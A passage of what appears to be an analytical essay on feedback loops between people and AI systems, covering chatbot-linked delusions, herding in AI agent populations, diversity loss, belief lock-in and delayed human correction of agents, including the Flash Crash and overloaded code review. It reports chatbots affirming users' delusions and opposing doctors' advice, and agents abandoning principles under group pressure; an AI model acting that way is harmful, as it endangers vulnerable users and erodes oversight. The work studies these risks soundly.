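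The labels are another weakness. About a third of the user messages that the labelling program marked as delusional were not delusional according to a majority of three human raters. The program also used the three preceding messages as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the program more likely to label the user's next message as delusional. This would make the chatbot's influence look stronger than it was.

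### Cause or amplifier

Even if we accept that these conversations happened, individual cases rarely show how much harm the chatbots did. People incorporated radio and television into their delusions long before chatbots existed, and some users might have become just as ill without a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine, which can itself distort a person's sense of reality. Kurir's *AI psihoza zavladala svetom* reports another case, published in *BMC Psychiatry* in June 2026, in which a chatbot affirmed a man's delusions and opposed his doctors' advice. His psychosis was substance-induced, and the doctors who described the case wrote that nobody could prove the chatbot had caused it.

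Case counts also can't show how common harm is unless we know how many people they were drawn from. The Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, but people who came to no harm have no reason to contact such a group. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center instead used medical records and found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their condition and blurred their sense of what was real, according to Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026). They made up 0.013% of the center's psychiatric patients, which implies a total of about 215,000.

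The true rate among chatbot users could be higher, because many of the 215,000 patients may never have used a chatbot and medical notes mention one only if the subject comes up. It could also be lower, because psychiatric patients are more likely than other people to become psychotic. Multiplying 0.013% by the number of people who use ChatGPT would therefore be a mistake.

The same records give some idea of whether people were already unwell. For 17 of the 28 patients (61%), this was their first psychotic episode, compared with about 18% of patients who had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. The 28 did not differ from other patients in their number of hospital stays, psychiatric prescriptions or suicide attempts, according to a companion article, Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026). *"AI psychosis" appears rare but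 real* (Dolan, 2026) describes the suggestion that people in a first episode may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot that validates distorted beliefs.

Not all of these people were long-standing patients. But a first episode can begin before anyone diagnoses it, and a person whose thoughts are already becoming strange may turn to a chatbot to discuss them. The researchers judged that the chatbot had reinforced already distorted ideas in 18 of the 28 cases, and had triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Most of the cases therefore fit amplification better than creation. About 86% of the documented interactions took place after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That model's agreeableness might explain this, but chatbots were also becoming more popular.

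An experiment that tried to induce delusions would be unethical, as Mehta and colleagues note, so the evidence on causes is likely to remain indirect. Researchers can, however, run trials of chatbots meant to help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a generative AI chatbot, and their symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. Because participants were assigned at random, this is stronger evidence of benefit than the chat logs are of harm. But the trial compared the chatbot with no treatment, and the participants had conditions other than psychosis, so a chatbot that helps someone with depression could still make a delusion worse.

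## Herding and loss of diversity in mixed populations

A chatbot can reinforce one person's belief by agreeing with her, but in a larger group, beliefs and tastes can reinforce themselves without such agreement. If each member sees what earlier members chose and takes it as a sign of quality, chance early choices can determine what most of the group chooses.

### Herding and self-correction

In the Music Lab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let visitors to an online market listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They ran nine separate copies of the market, called worlds. In one world, visitors saw only the songs. In the other eight, they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The worlds with counts had bigger hits and bigger flops, and a song's success varied more from one world to the next. Since every world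 began with all counts at zero, this variation suggests that appeal alone did not decide a song's success. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that also sorted the songs by downloads.

Herding means following other people's choices instead of one's own judgement. It becomes a cascade when each choice leads more people to choose the same thing, as when a download raises a song's count and the higher count attracts more downloads. A cascade self-corrects if later choices move back towards what people would choose on their own.

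Whether this happens depends on how people copy. Suppose 60% of listeners would pick song A over song B if left alone, but by luck only 40 of the first 100 did. Among later listeners, a fraction s each copy one earlier listener picked at random, and the rest follow their own taste. The chance that the next listener picks A is then 0.6(1 − s) plus s times A's current share. This is always closer to 60% than the current share is, so the gap between A's share and 60% shrinks, roughly in proportion to n^−(1−s), where n is the total number of listeners so far. If half of later listeners copy, the total must grow fourfold, to 400, to halve the gap, and if nine in ten copy, it must grow 1,024-fold, to about 100,000.

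This correction depends on people copying in proportion to popularity. If they favour the leading song more strongly than that, as the earlier recommender did by always suggesting the song with more plays, the wrong song can stay ahead forever.

### AI agents in the music market

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of people. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. The researchers tested 13 language models and built 17 worlds for each, with 168,480 agents in total. One independent world had 1,440 agents, who did not see how many times each song had been recommended. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each and showed these counts, which were updated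 after each recommendation. Eight of them listed the songs in random order, which the researchers call weak influence, and eight sorted the songs by count, which they call strong influence.

Every model herded. The researchers measured how far songs' shares of recommendations moved from their shares in the independent world, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the shares match. On average, the divergence was about nine times as high for the AI populations as for the Music Lab's human visitors under weak influence, and about four times as high under strong influence. These multiples overstate the difference in how far the shares moved, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift. For two equally good songs, a shift from 50% to 65% is three times as large as a shift from 50% to 55%, but its divergence is about nine times as high.

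The gap was narrower under strong influence because sorting the list affected people more than it affected the models. People tend to pick from the top of a long list even when the order is arbitrary, whereas most of the models picked about equally from every position. The models therefore seem to have responded mainly to the counts themselves.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were less affected. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Models that scored higher on a general capability index also diverged less, although under weak influence this relationship just missed statistical significance. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models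 to herd less on simple tasks like this one, but warn that herding might return with harder tasks or with agents that can talk to and reward each other.

For all 13 models under strong influence, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. The same was true of people. Under weak influence, it was true of 12 of the models but not of people.

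The human and AI worlds differed most clearly in self-correction. Hashemi and colleagues split the choices in each world into an earlier and a later half, and compared both with the independent ranking. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the later half matched the ranking better. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. In the AI worlds, the correlation rose in some and fell in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Reasoning models herded less, but they didn't reliably self-correct either.

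AI cascades may still correct themselves slowly. If nine in ten agents copied as described above, the error would shrink by only 7% between the 360th agent and the 720th, which would be hard to detect. Recommendations also stayed positively correlated with songs' independent appeal in every population, so good songs kept some advantage.

The comparison with people is rough as well. The Music Lab's visitors listened to as many songs as they liked and downloaded their favourites. The agents read the lyrics of different songs, had to pick exactly four and made recommendations. Letting them pick 12 reduced the herding, so the size of the effect depends partly on the experiment's design. Each population also used a single model, and agents that share a model may share a bias toward popular songs. Most importantly for mixed populations, no people took part, so we can't tell whether human listeners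 would have corrected the agents or followed them.

Training models to resist their peers may also make them less willing to accept correct answers from other agents. Hashemi and colleagues cite tests of 23 models in which methods that helped a model reject other agents' wrong answers generally had this effect.

### Groups that mix people and AI

Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, distinguish novelty, which is how far a single work departs from earlier ones, from diversity, which is how much the works in a set differ from each other. AI can raise novelty while lowering diversity. In a study they review, people invented toys that used a brick and a fan. Every idea was unique when people worked without help, but 94% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT overlapped with other people's, and nine participants independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze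 Castle".

Those participants worked separately, so there was no feedback between them. Three other experiments let people and AI agents build on each other's output.

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) compared three grids of 25 places, one with only people, one with only GPT-4o agents and one with a mixture. Every place began with the same story about a man called John, who can't find his door key because his cat is playing with it indoors. In each of 25 rounds, a new participant at each place chose a story from the neighbouring places and elaborated on it. The AI-only stories were the most varied at first, but they drifted towards dreams and outer space and grew more alike. The people-only stories kept John, the cat and the key to the end. The mixed grid started with about as little variety as the people-only grid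 and finished with the most of the three.

However, raters gave the mixed stories the lowest average score for creativity, 2.3 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the people-only stories and 3.6 for the AI-only ones. The number of participants suggests that each condition was a single grid, so chance may account for some of the differences.

In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked players to guess a hidden word, such as "compass". After each guess, the player saw a score for how close its meaning was to the hidden word. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each round began with the best guess from the previous round. Lexical diversity, the share of guesses in a game that were different words, was 0.86 for people who played all ten rounds alone, 0.58 for mixed groups of people and AI agents, and 0.37 for AI agents only. The mixed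 groups scored highest overall and the AI-only groups lowest. More variety did not always lead to higher scores, since people playing alone scored lower than people-only groups, whose members passed their guesses on to each other. The people-only groups caught up with the mixed groups by the last two rounds.

The third experiment had the opposite result. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) filled a similar grid with statements for and against the claim that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. Over eight rounds, participants chose the statement they thought their neighbours would most agree with and reworded it. The researchers scored each statement as −1, 0 or 1 and used the variance to measure polarisation. The mixed human-AI grid ended with the least polarisation, and no statements against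 the claim remained in it.

| Experiment | Measure (higher means more variety) | People only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiiku and colleagues | difference between stories, averaged over all rounds | 0.82 | 0.86, after a rise of 0.10 | 0.88, despite a fall of 0.03 |
| Li and colleagues | share of different words | 0.86 (playing alone) | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Gaubert and colleagues | variance of opinions at the end | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

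Gaubert and colleagues call their results preliminary because the people-only and mixed grids ran only once. The AI-only grid ran 21 times, and the 95% confidence interval for its average final variance was 0.22 to 0.49, so a single run typically landed about 0.3 away from the average. If the other grids vary as much, the gap between 0.45 and 0.20 could easily be chance. The final variance also depended on the instructions, and was 0.57 when the researchers told AI-only grids to give their own opinions instead of looking for agreement.

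Even the order of people and AI in the table depends on the task. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) found that stories from chains of human writers were far more diverse than those from AI chains, the opposite of what Shiiku and colleagues found. Repeated revision then lowered the diversity of the human stories and slightly raised that of the AI ones. The starting material may explain the conflict. If everyone begins with the same finished story about John and people tend to keep what they inherit, their stories will stay similar. A writing prompt gives people more room to write different stories. The studies also measured diversity differently, one by the words stories share and the other by a numerical representation of their meaning.

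### Why a mixture can keep more variety

The word game gives the best evidence on why people and AI might complement each other. People explored (tried something quite different) when the guess they inherited was poor and exploited (refined that guess) when it was good. In AI-only groups, the AI agents stayed close to the inherited guess in 99% of rounds, however badly it scored. In mixed groups, a person could move the search to a very different word, and the next AI agent would then try words close to that one. The AI agents scored much better in mixed groups than in AI-only groups, while people's scores hardly changed.

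Some of the benefit came simply from combining different kinds of player. Groups that mixed two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1, averaged 72.8, compared with 65.3 and 64.1 for the models separately. Groups that mixed Gemini with people averaged 87.8. Adding a second model to Gemini therefore raised the score about a third as much as adding people did.

In story writing, people kept the characters and objects they received, while AI agents replaced them. Shiiku and colleagues suggest that this gave the mixed grid both continuity and new material. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

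A mixture can also be more diverse than either of its parts for a purely arithmetical reason. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, measure diversity as the average difference between two works picked at random. Suppose a share x of authors use an AI assistant. The two works are both unaided with probability (1 − x)², both assisted with probability x², and one of each with probability 2x(1 − x). So

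diversity = (1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M,

where H is the average difference between two unaided works, A between two assisted works, and M between an unaided work and an assisted one.

Suppose the average difference is 0.5 between two unaided works (H), 0.2 between two assisted works (A), and 0.8 between an assisted work and an unaided one (M). Diversity, the average difference across all pairs, starts at 0.5, rises to 0.6 when a third of authors use the assistant, returns to 0.5 when two-thirds do, and falls to 0.2 when everyone does. It rises at first because the early assisted works are unlike the unaided ones, then falls as more of the works are assisted and resemble each other. This initial rise occurs whenever M is greater than H, so a study of early adopters could find a benefit that later reverses.

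Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 works for each task and each way of working, then combined them in different proportions to simulate different levels of AI adoption. As the simulated share of people using a typical assistant grew, average quality rose but diversity generally fell, most steeply if people copied the AI's answer. One task was to explain why the stars might be disappearing one by one. Unaided people suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a massive cloud and aliens feeding on the stars' energy, while three sample answers from the AI all involved dark matter or something like it.

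The loss of diversity depended on how people and the AI divided the work. When the AI suggested ideas and people wrote the answers, diversity at full adoption was above the unaided level for scientific hypotheses and slightly below it for stories. An assistant that drew on five different models and a range of invented personas also preserved more diversity in most settings. Nobody in the study saw anyone else's work, so the study measures the effect of sharing an assistant but not any feedback that would follow.

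### Models that learn from earlier models

The models discussed so far stay the same while the groups change, but over months developers also train new models on text that earlier models wrote or influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), cites work by Shumailov and colleagues on model collapse, where training on model-generated data degrades a model's performance. Youngblood and colleagues describe the risk for culture as outputs narrowing towards a few dominant traits.

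A small calculation illustrates when fresh human text prevents this. Let v be the variety of a model's output, where 1 is the variety of people who write without AI. Suppose that each new model reproduces 90% of the variety in its training text, and that people wrote a share f of that text and the previous model wrote the rest. If we ignore differences between the two kinds of text,

v(t+1) = 0.9[f + (1 − f)v(t)].

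With no human text, variety falls from 1 to 0.35 after ten generations and eventually to zero. If a tenth of the text is human, variety settles at 0.47, and if half is, at 0.82. Any steady share of human text therefore prevents complete collapse in this example, but with a small share, about half the variety is still lost.

This assumes that people go on writing as they did before. Suppose instead that models influence how people write, so that the variety of people's writing is 0.2 + 0.8v, where v is the variety of the models' output. Even if people write half of the training text, v then settles at 0.47, the same level as if they wrote only a tenth of it but were not influenced by models. A developer who wants fresh data therefore needs to know both whether a person wrote the text and how much models have influenced that person's writing. The numbers are invented, and real developers also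 filter and select their training data.

Qiu and colleagues study a similar loop in beliefs. They define lock-in as a set of ideas becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. In their model, many users and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes a new noisy measurement every round. The AI combines the users' stated beliefs and broadcasts the result, and each user combines this with her own measurements. She mistakenly treats the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already includes the beliefs that she and the other users stated earlier, so the same evidence is counted again every round.

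Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the AI adds up a tenth of each user's evidence, which makes ten users' worth. Each user then takes in a tenth of that, or one user's worth, so old evidence returns at full strength. In general, the gain for one trip is

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂.

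Qiu and colleagues prove that the users' beliefs converge to the truth if the gain is at most 1, and with probability 1 do not if it is above 1. This is the spectral radius condition for retraining, applied to a table of who trusts whom. If both weights are 0.11, the gain is 1.21. Chance errors in the first measurements then grow by 21% with each pass around the loop, and later measurements never outweigh them.

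New human data arrive every round in this model, but above the threshold they don't prevent lock-in, because recycled evidence grows faster than the new data come in. Below the threshold, the recycled evidence fades and the new data determine the outcome.

A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could easily cross the threshold if it adds up their evidence. If it averages their beliefs instead, λ₁ is 1 divided by the number of users, and the gain is λ₂, which stays below 1 for anyone who trusts the AI less than her own evidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people give each opinion less weight in a larger group. They also note that their model leaves out influences such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data.

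They tested the idea in a simulation of 100 users and an AI authority, all played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The users discussed contested questions, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In one run, their views started in two camps and clustered closely around a single position after 200 rounds. The questions were largely matters of opinion, so the simulation shows that views converged but gives little evidence about whether they became false.

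Qiu and colleagues also analyzed real conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of new versions and stayed lower, though in some cases it rose over time. They call this the first real-world evidence of such a loop. The evidence is suggestive, but the drop could also have occurred because new versions attracted different users or uses. In addition, beliefs in their model converge even below the threshold, where everyone learns the truth, so a fall in diversity could reflect either lock-in to an error or successful learning.

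The lasting influence of AI agents on a population can also be useful. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment with three AI agents in the first generation of a population. The agents introduced a counterintuitive strategy that only 1 in 600 people had found alone, and the strategy spread and survived through four later all-human generations.

### From aligned assistants to an aligned group

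These findings suggest an argument that aligning each AI system does not align the population as a whole. Each assistant gives its user a better result than the user would have reached alone, but the results become more alike because the assistants do. The population then loses variety it needed, even though every user is satisfied and nobody asked any assistant to reduce that variety.

Suppose 100 laboratories are looking for a treatment for the same disease. Working alone, each picks a different approach with a 5% chance of success. With AI assistants, each picks an approach with a 10% chance, but the assistants all suggest the same five approaches, and laboratories that share an approach succeed or fail together. Each laboratory's chance has doubled, so the expected number of successful laboratories has risen from 5 to 10, but the chance that anyone finds a treatment has fallen from 99%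 to 41%. If one laboratory went back to its own approach, its chance of success would halve, and the chance that anyone finds a treatment would rise only to 44%.

The claim that each user benefits is well supported for quality and effort, as in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. But their raters judged each work separately, so the fiftieth similar hypothesis about dark matter could score as well as the first. Part of the value of a job application or a toy's name lies in standing out. If everyone uses the same assistant to write them, users may be worse off by their own standards, and each user could then recognise the fault.

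Whether people's results grow alike depends on how they use AI assistants and on how many kinds of assistant there are. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which different models also gave similar answers, so switching between rival assistants may help less than one would hope. AI isn't the only cause of convergence. According to Youngblood and colleagues, the variety of opening moves in the board game Go peaked in the early 1980s, long before AI programs could beat the best players, and fell as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones.

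The need for variety is the most questionable part of the argument, because it depends on the task. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research that pictures problems as landscapes whose peaks are good solutions. Groups that share solutions quickly do best when there is a single peak, but when there are many peaks of different heights, they tend to settle on a low one, and groups whose members copy each other less do better. The laboratories need only one success between them, so duplication wastes effort. But if 100 pupils each want a clear explanation of fractions, it hardly matters that they all get the same one.

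One reply is that a well-aligned assistant would take these effects into account. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a definition, under which an AI agent is aligned in a society only if it pursues its tasks without compromising the plurality of users' preferences and values or humanity's well-being. The assistants that sent 100 laboratories to the same five approaches would arguably fail this test, so they would not be an example of aligned systems producing a bad collective outcome.

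I think this reply answers the argument as a matter of definition, but it leaves a real conflict between the user and the group. An assistant wouldn't need to know what every other laboratory was doing, since it could pick at random from a longer list. Suppose there are 100 approaches with a 7% chance each, and the assistants spread the laboratories evenly among them. The chance that someone finds a treatment is then above 99%, but each laboratory's own chance is 7% instead of the 10% it could have had. Some laboratories would gladly accept this, but one that will close unless its own project succeeds might not. It would have reason to feel misled if its assistant withheld the best suggestion without telling it.

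Großmann draws the stronger conclusion that alignment does not compose, so developers must establish it separately for single systems, groups and society. Among the supporting studies, De Marzo and colleagues (2026) counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default position, and found that pressure to conform could push whole populations of such agents to the opposite position. Shen and colleagues (2026) used models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic gives its model Claude, and found that organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics.

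Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. An agent that gives up its position under pressure, or its principles when it joins a team, may not have been well aligned to begin with. The studies are therefore better evidence that developers shouldn't rely on tests of single agents than that no agent can stay aligned in a group. To find out whether an assistant stays aligned in groups, a developer would have to test many copies of it together, preferably with people among them.

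## Delay when people correct AI agents

Even good tests miss some faults, so people also have to correct AI agents while the agents are working. This should act as damping feedback, because people try to reduce any error they notice. But agents can do a lot before anyone notices. For example, OpenAI did not identify its agents' likely part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, until about a week later. If an error has changed by the time people correct it, the correction can make it larger.

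### Acting on old information

Suppose an AI agent orders bread for a supermarket and starts ordering 100 loaves a day too many. Every evening, the manager changes its standing order by 80% of the excess in her latest report. Let e(t) be the excess on day t, g the strength of her correction, and d the age of the report in days. Then

e(t+1) = e(t) − g·e(t−d).

With g = 0.8 and no excess before day 0, the results depend on how old the report is.

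| Age of report | Excess loaves from day 0 to day 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| current | 100, 20, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | settles within days |
| one day | 100, 100, 20, −60, −76, −28, 33, 55, 29, −15, −38 | shrinking swings |
| two days | 100, 100, 100, 20, −60, −140, −156, −108, 4, 129, 215 | growing swings |

With the two-day-old report, the manager first learns of the excess on day 2 and cuts the order by 80 loaves, which is almost enough. But her next two reports describe days 1 and 2, before the cut took effect. Each shows an excess of 100, so she cuts 80 more loaves both times, for a total cut of 240 loaves to correct an excess of 100.

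With a current report, each day multiplies the excess by 1 − g, so the order settles if g is between 0 and 2. With a one-day-old report, if we assume each day multiplies the excess by some number z, the equation becomes z² = z − g. If g is above 1/4, the two solutions are complex numbers, so the order swings. The solutions are equal in size and their product is g, so each day multiplies the size of the swings by √g. The swings die out only if g is below 1. When g is 0.8, they shrink by about a tenth a day.

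If the report is two days old, the equation is z³ = z² − g and the limit on g is 0.618, so the swings grow by about 8% a day when g is 0.8. For a delay of d days, the limit is 2 sin(90°/(2d + 1)), which falls to 0.15 at ten days.

Slower information therefore calls for smaller corrections. If the manager corrects only 20% of the reported excess, the excess still falls to 80, 60, 40, 24, 12 and 4 loaves on days 3 to 8, even though her reports are two days old, and the order is never more than about 4 loaves short. She could also keep correcting by 80%, but only every third day, so that each report she uses reflects her last correction. The excess would then be 100 for three days, 20 for the next three and 4 after that.

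Correction can also be too weak if the error grows by itself, as in a cascade among agents. Suppose the ordering agent treats its own past orders as evidence of demand, so that the excess would grow by 20% a day without correction. With the two-day-old report, g must be above 0.2 to keep up with the growth and below about 0.57 to avoid growing swings. If the excess would grow by 50% a day, no value of g does both, so the manager needs faster information, a better rule or a way to stop the agent.

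Under a better rule, the manager would account for earlier corrections that the report doesn't reflect yet. But she would need to know what each correction does, which is difficult when several agents contribute to the result.

### Blaming the wrong agent

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this difficulty with a naval battle game. The researchers recruited 30 people who played video games and analysed the results of 26. Each player divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI agent advised the player on defence and another on attack, and the player had 30 seconds to decide. Players saw their final score at the end of the game. After two practice games, each player completed six more.

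The score depended mainly on the timing of the defence. Players did best when they sent defenders late and gradually, but the defence agent recommended sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack mattered less, yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. After a good game, they were more likely to keep attacking early. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed their losses on too little defence and so held aircraft back instead of changing when they sent defenders.

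This explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no group with immediate feedback or a single adviser, so it can't show that delay or the number of agents caused the mistake. The screen showed a running score, so feedback was not entirely delayed. The difficulty also changed from game to game, which may have affected how people played. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from what players changed and did not analyse the players' own explanations. They identified the best defence from scores in these games and did not prove that it was best.

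A correction based on misplaced blame leaves the original fault in place and can add another. Suppose one of the supermarket's agents forecasts how many customers will come, and a second orders half a loaf for each. The first agent forecasts 1,200 customers but only 1,000 come, so the supermarket gets 600 loaves instead of 500. The manager blames the ordering agent and cuts its rate to 0.417 loaves per customer. The order is now correct, and her reports show no excess bread. But the supermarket also uses the forecast to schedule staff, so it still pays too many people. If a developer later fixes the forecast, the bread order will fall to 417 loaves, and the fix will seem to have caused the shortage.

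### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about 40 minutes. The trading programs involved were much simpler than today's AI agents, but they too acted faster than people could correct them. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

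According to the official summary, reproduced in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010), a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts at 2:32 p.m. These futures, which follow the S&P 500 share index, were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade rapidly and rarely hold contracts for long, probably bought the first contracts. They soon began selling to each other and to the fund's other potential buyers. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

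The algorithm in effect treated volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb, but volume can also be high because traders are passing the same contracts around. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. If each contract the algorithm sells leads to k contracts of trading in total, the algorithm sells another 0.09k contracts in the next minute, so the feedback has a gain above 1 if k is more than about 11.

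People were also part of the loop. Some market-makers, who normally stand ready to both buy and sell, offered worse prices or withdrew, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash*. Others switched to manual trading but couldn't keep up with the volume. Withdrawing was a sensible precaution for each market-maker, but it left fewer buyers. By 2:45:28, remaining buy orders for E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

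At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard responds when a chain of waiting orders would move the price too far. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders but could not trade. An auction like the one that opens each trading day then set a new price. E-mini prices stabilised and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 they had almost returned to their level before the drop.

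The timing suggests that the pause helped, though we can't tell from one event what would have happened without it. Five seconds is too short for people to work out what has gone wrong, so the pause probably helped by letting buy orders build up. It directly protected only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 individual securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. According to the regulators' report, as quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*, none of the market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall, were triggered that day.

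The causes of the fall are still in dispute. The official account attributes much of it to the fund's sale. An earlier sale by the same fund supports this. That time, the fund used manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. In May 2010, it sold 75,000 in 20 minutes. But the algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in the next seven minutes or so, while E-mini prices were recovering. The size and speed of the sale therefore can't fully explain the fall. The number of willing buyers also mattered. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a lack of buyers earlier that afternoon.

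Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders didn't change their usual pattern of trading as prices fell, but a pattern that is harmless on a quiet day may still do damage during a crash. In a 2014 version of the paper, they wrote that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The published paper also cites rival accounts. Easley and colleagues found abnormal trading patterns in the hours before the crash, while Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the price of E-minis and that of a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. The data firm Nanex disputes that the selling fund's algorithm sent any orders for immediate sale, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were for immediate sale.

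### How much people can review

Delays grow when reviewers have too much to do. If agents make 110 changes a day and people can check 100, the backlog reaches 300 after 30 days, and a new change waits three days for review. An organisation can add reviewers, accept the delay or check less of the work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into the product per engineer. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This increase includes the effects of company-wide changes. The paper's main estimate of the increase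 associated with AI use is 1.46 times.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| merged | 91% | 85% |

Throughout the study, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment. This doesn't prove that they read them carelessly, because a good change may need no comment. But the number that the median reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled, while the number of reviews in which they wrote comments stayed at only about three a month.

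He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. Developers would probably have reverted more of the new code if it had been breaking the product immediately, so the results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

The merge and revert rates don't show that quality stayed the same. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality when the review that decides what to merge has changed. Reverts count only the problems that someone noticed and chose to undo, and they come late. Suppose developers revert 2% of changes three months after merging them, while the number of pull requests grows by 10% a month. Each month's reverts would then equal only 1.5% of that month's pull requests, although the code was no better. Neither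 measure captures hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain, and He and colleagues had no data on incidents that affected customers.

This company gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so it may not be typical. Evidence from open-source projects, where outsiders can contribute code, is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied such projects for AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traceable AI use. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it.

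*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without explicit review. Those from developers who owned little of the project's code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the opposite of the pattern for work by people alone. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were reviewed less often than people's, though this was improving, and that the typical project merged almost nothing without review. Different counting methods may explain some of the disagreement. *3100 Opinions* calculates a rate for each project before combining them, so a few large projects that merge thousands of unreviewed changes would hardly affect its results.

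### Limits, pauses, samples and AI reviewers

More human review does not always help. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan et al., 2026) notes that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that referring a decision to someone achieves little if they lack the time, context or expertise to make it.

An automatic limit takes effect without waiting for a person. If the supermarket's agent could order at most 50 loaves above last year's figure, and last year's figure still matched demand, the excess would be 50 on the first day instead of 100. The same limit might leave the shelves empty before a holiday. A limit also works only if the agent can't change what the limit is based on. The 9% target in the Flash Crash kept the fund's sales small relative to total trading, but those sales also increased total trading, which let the fund sell more.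 A minimum price would not have loosened as the fund sold.

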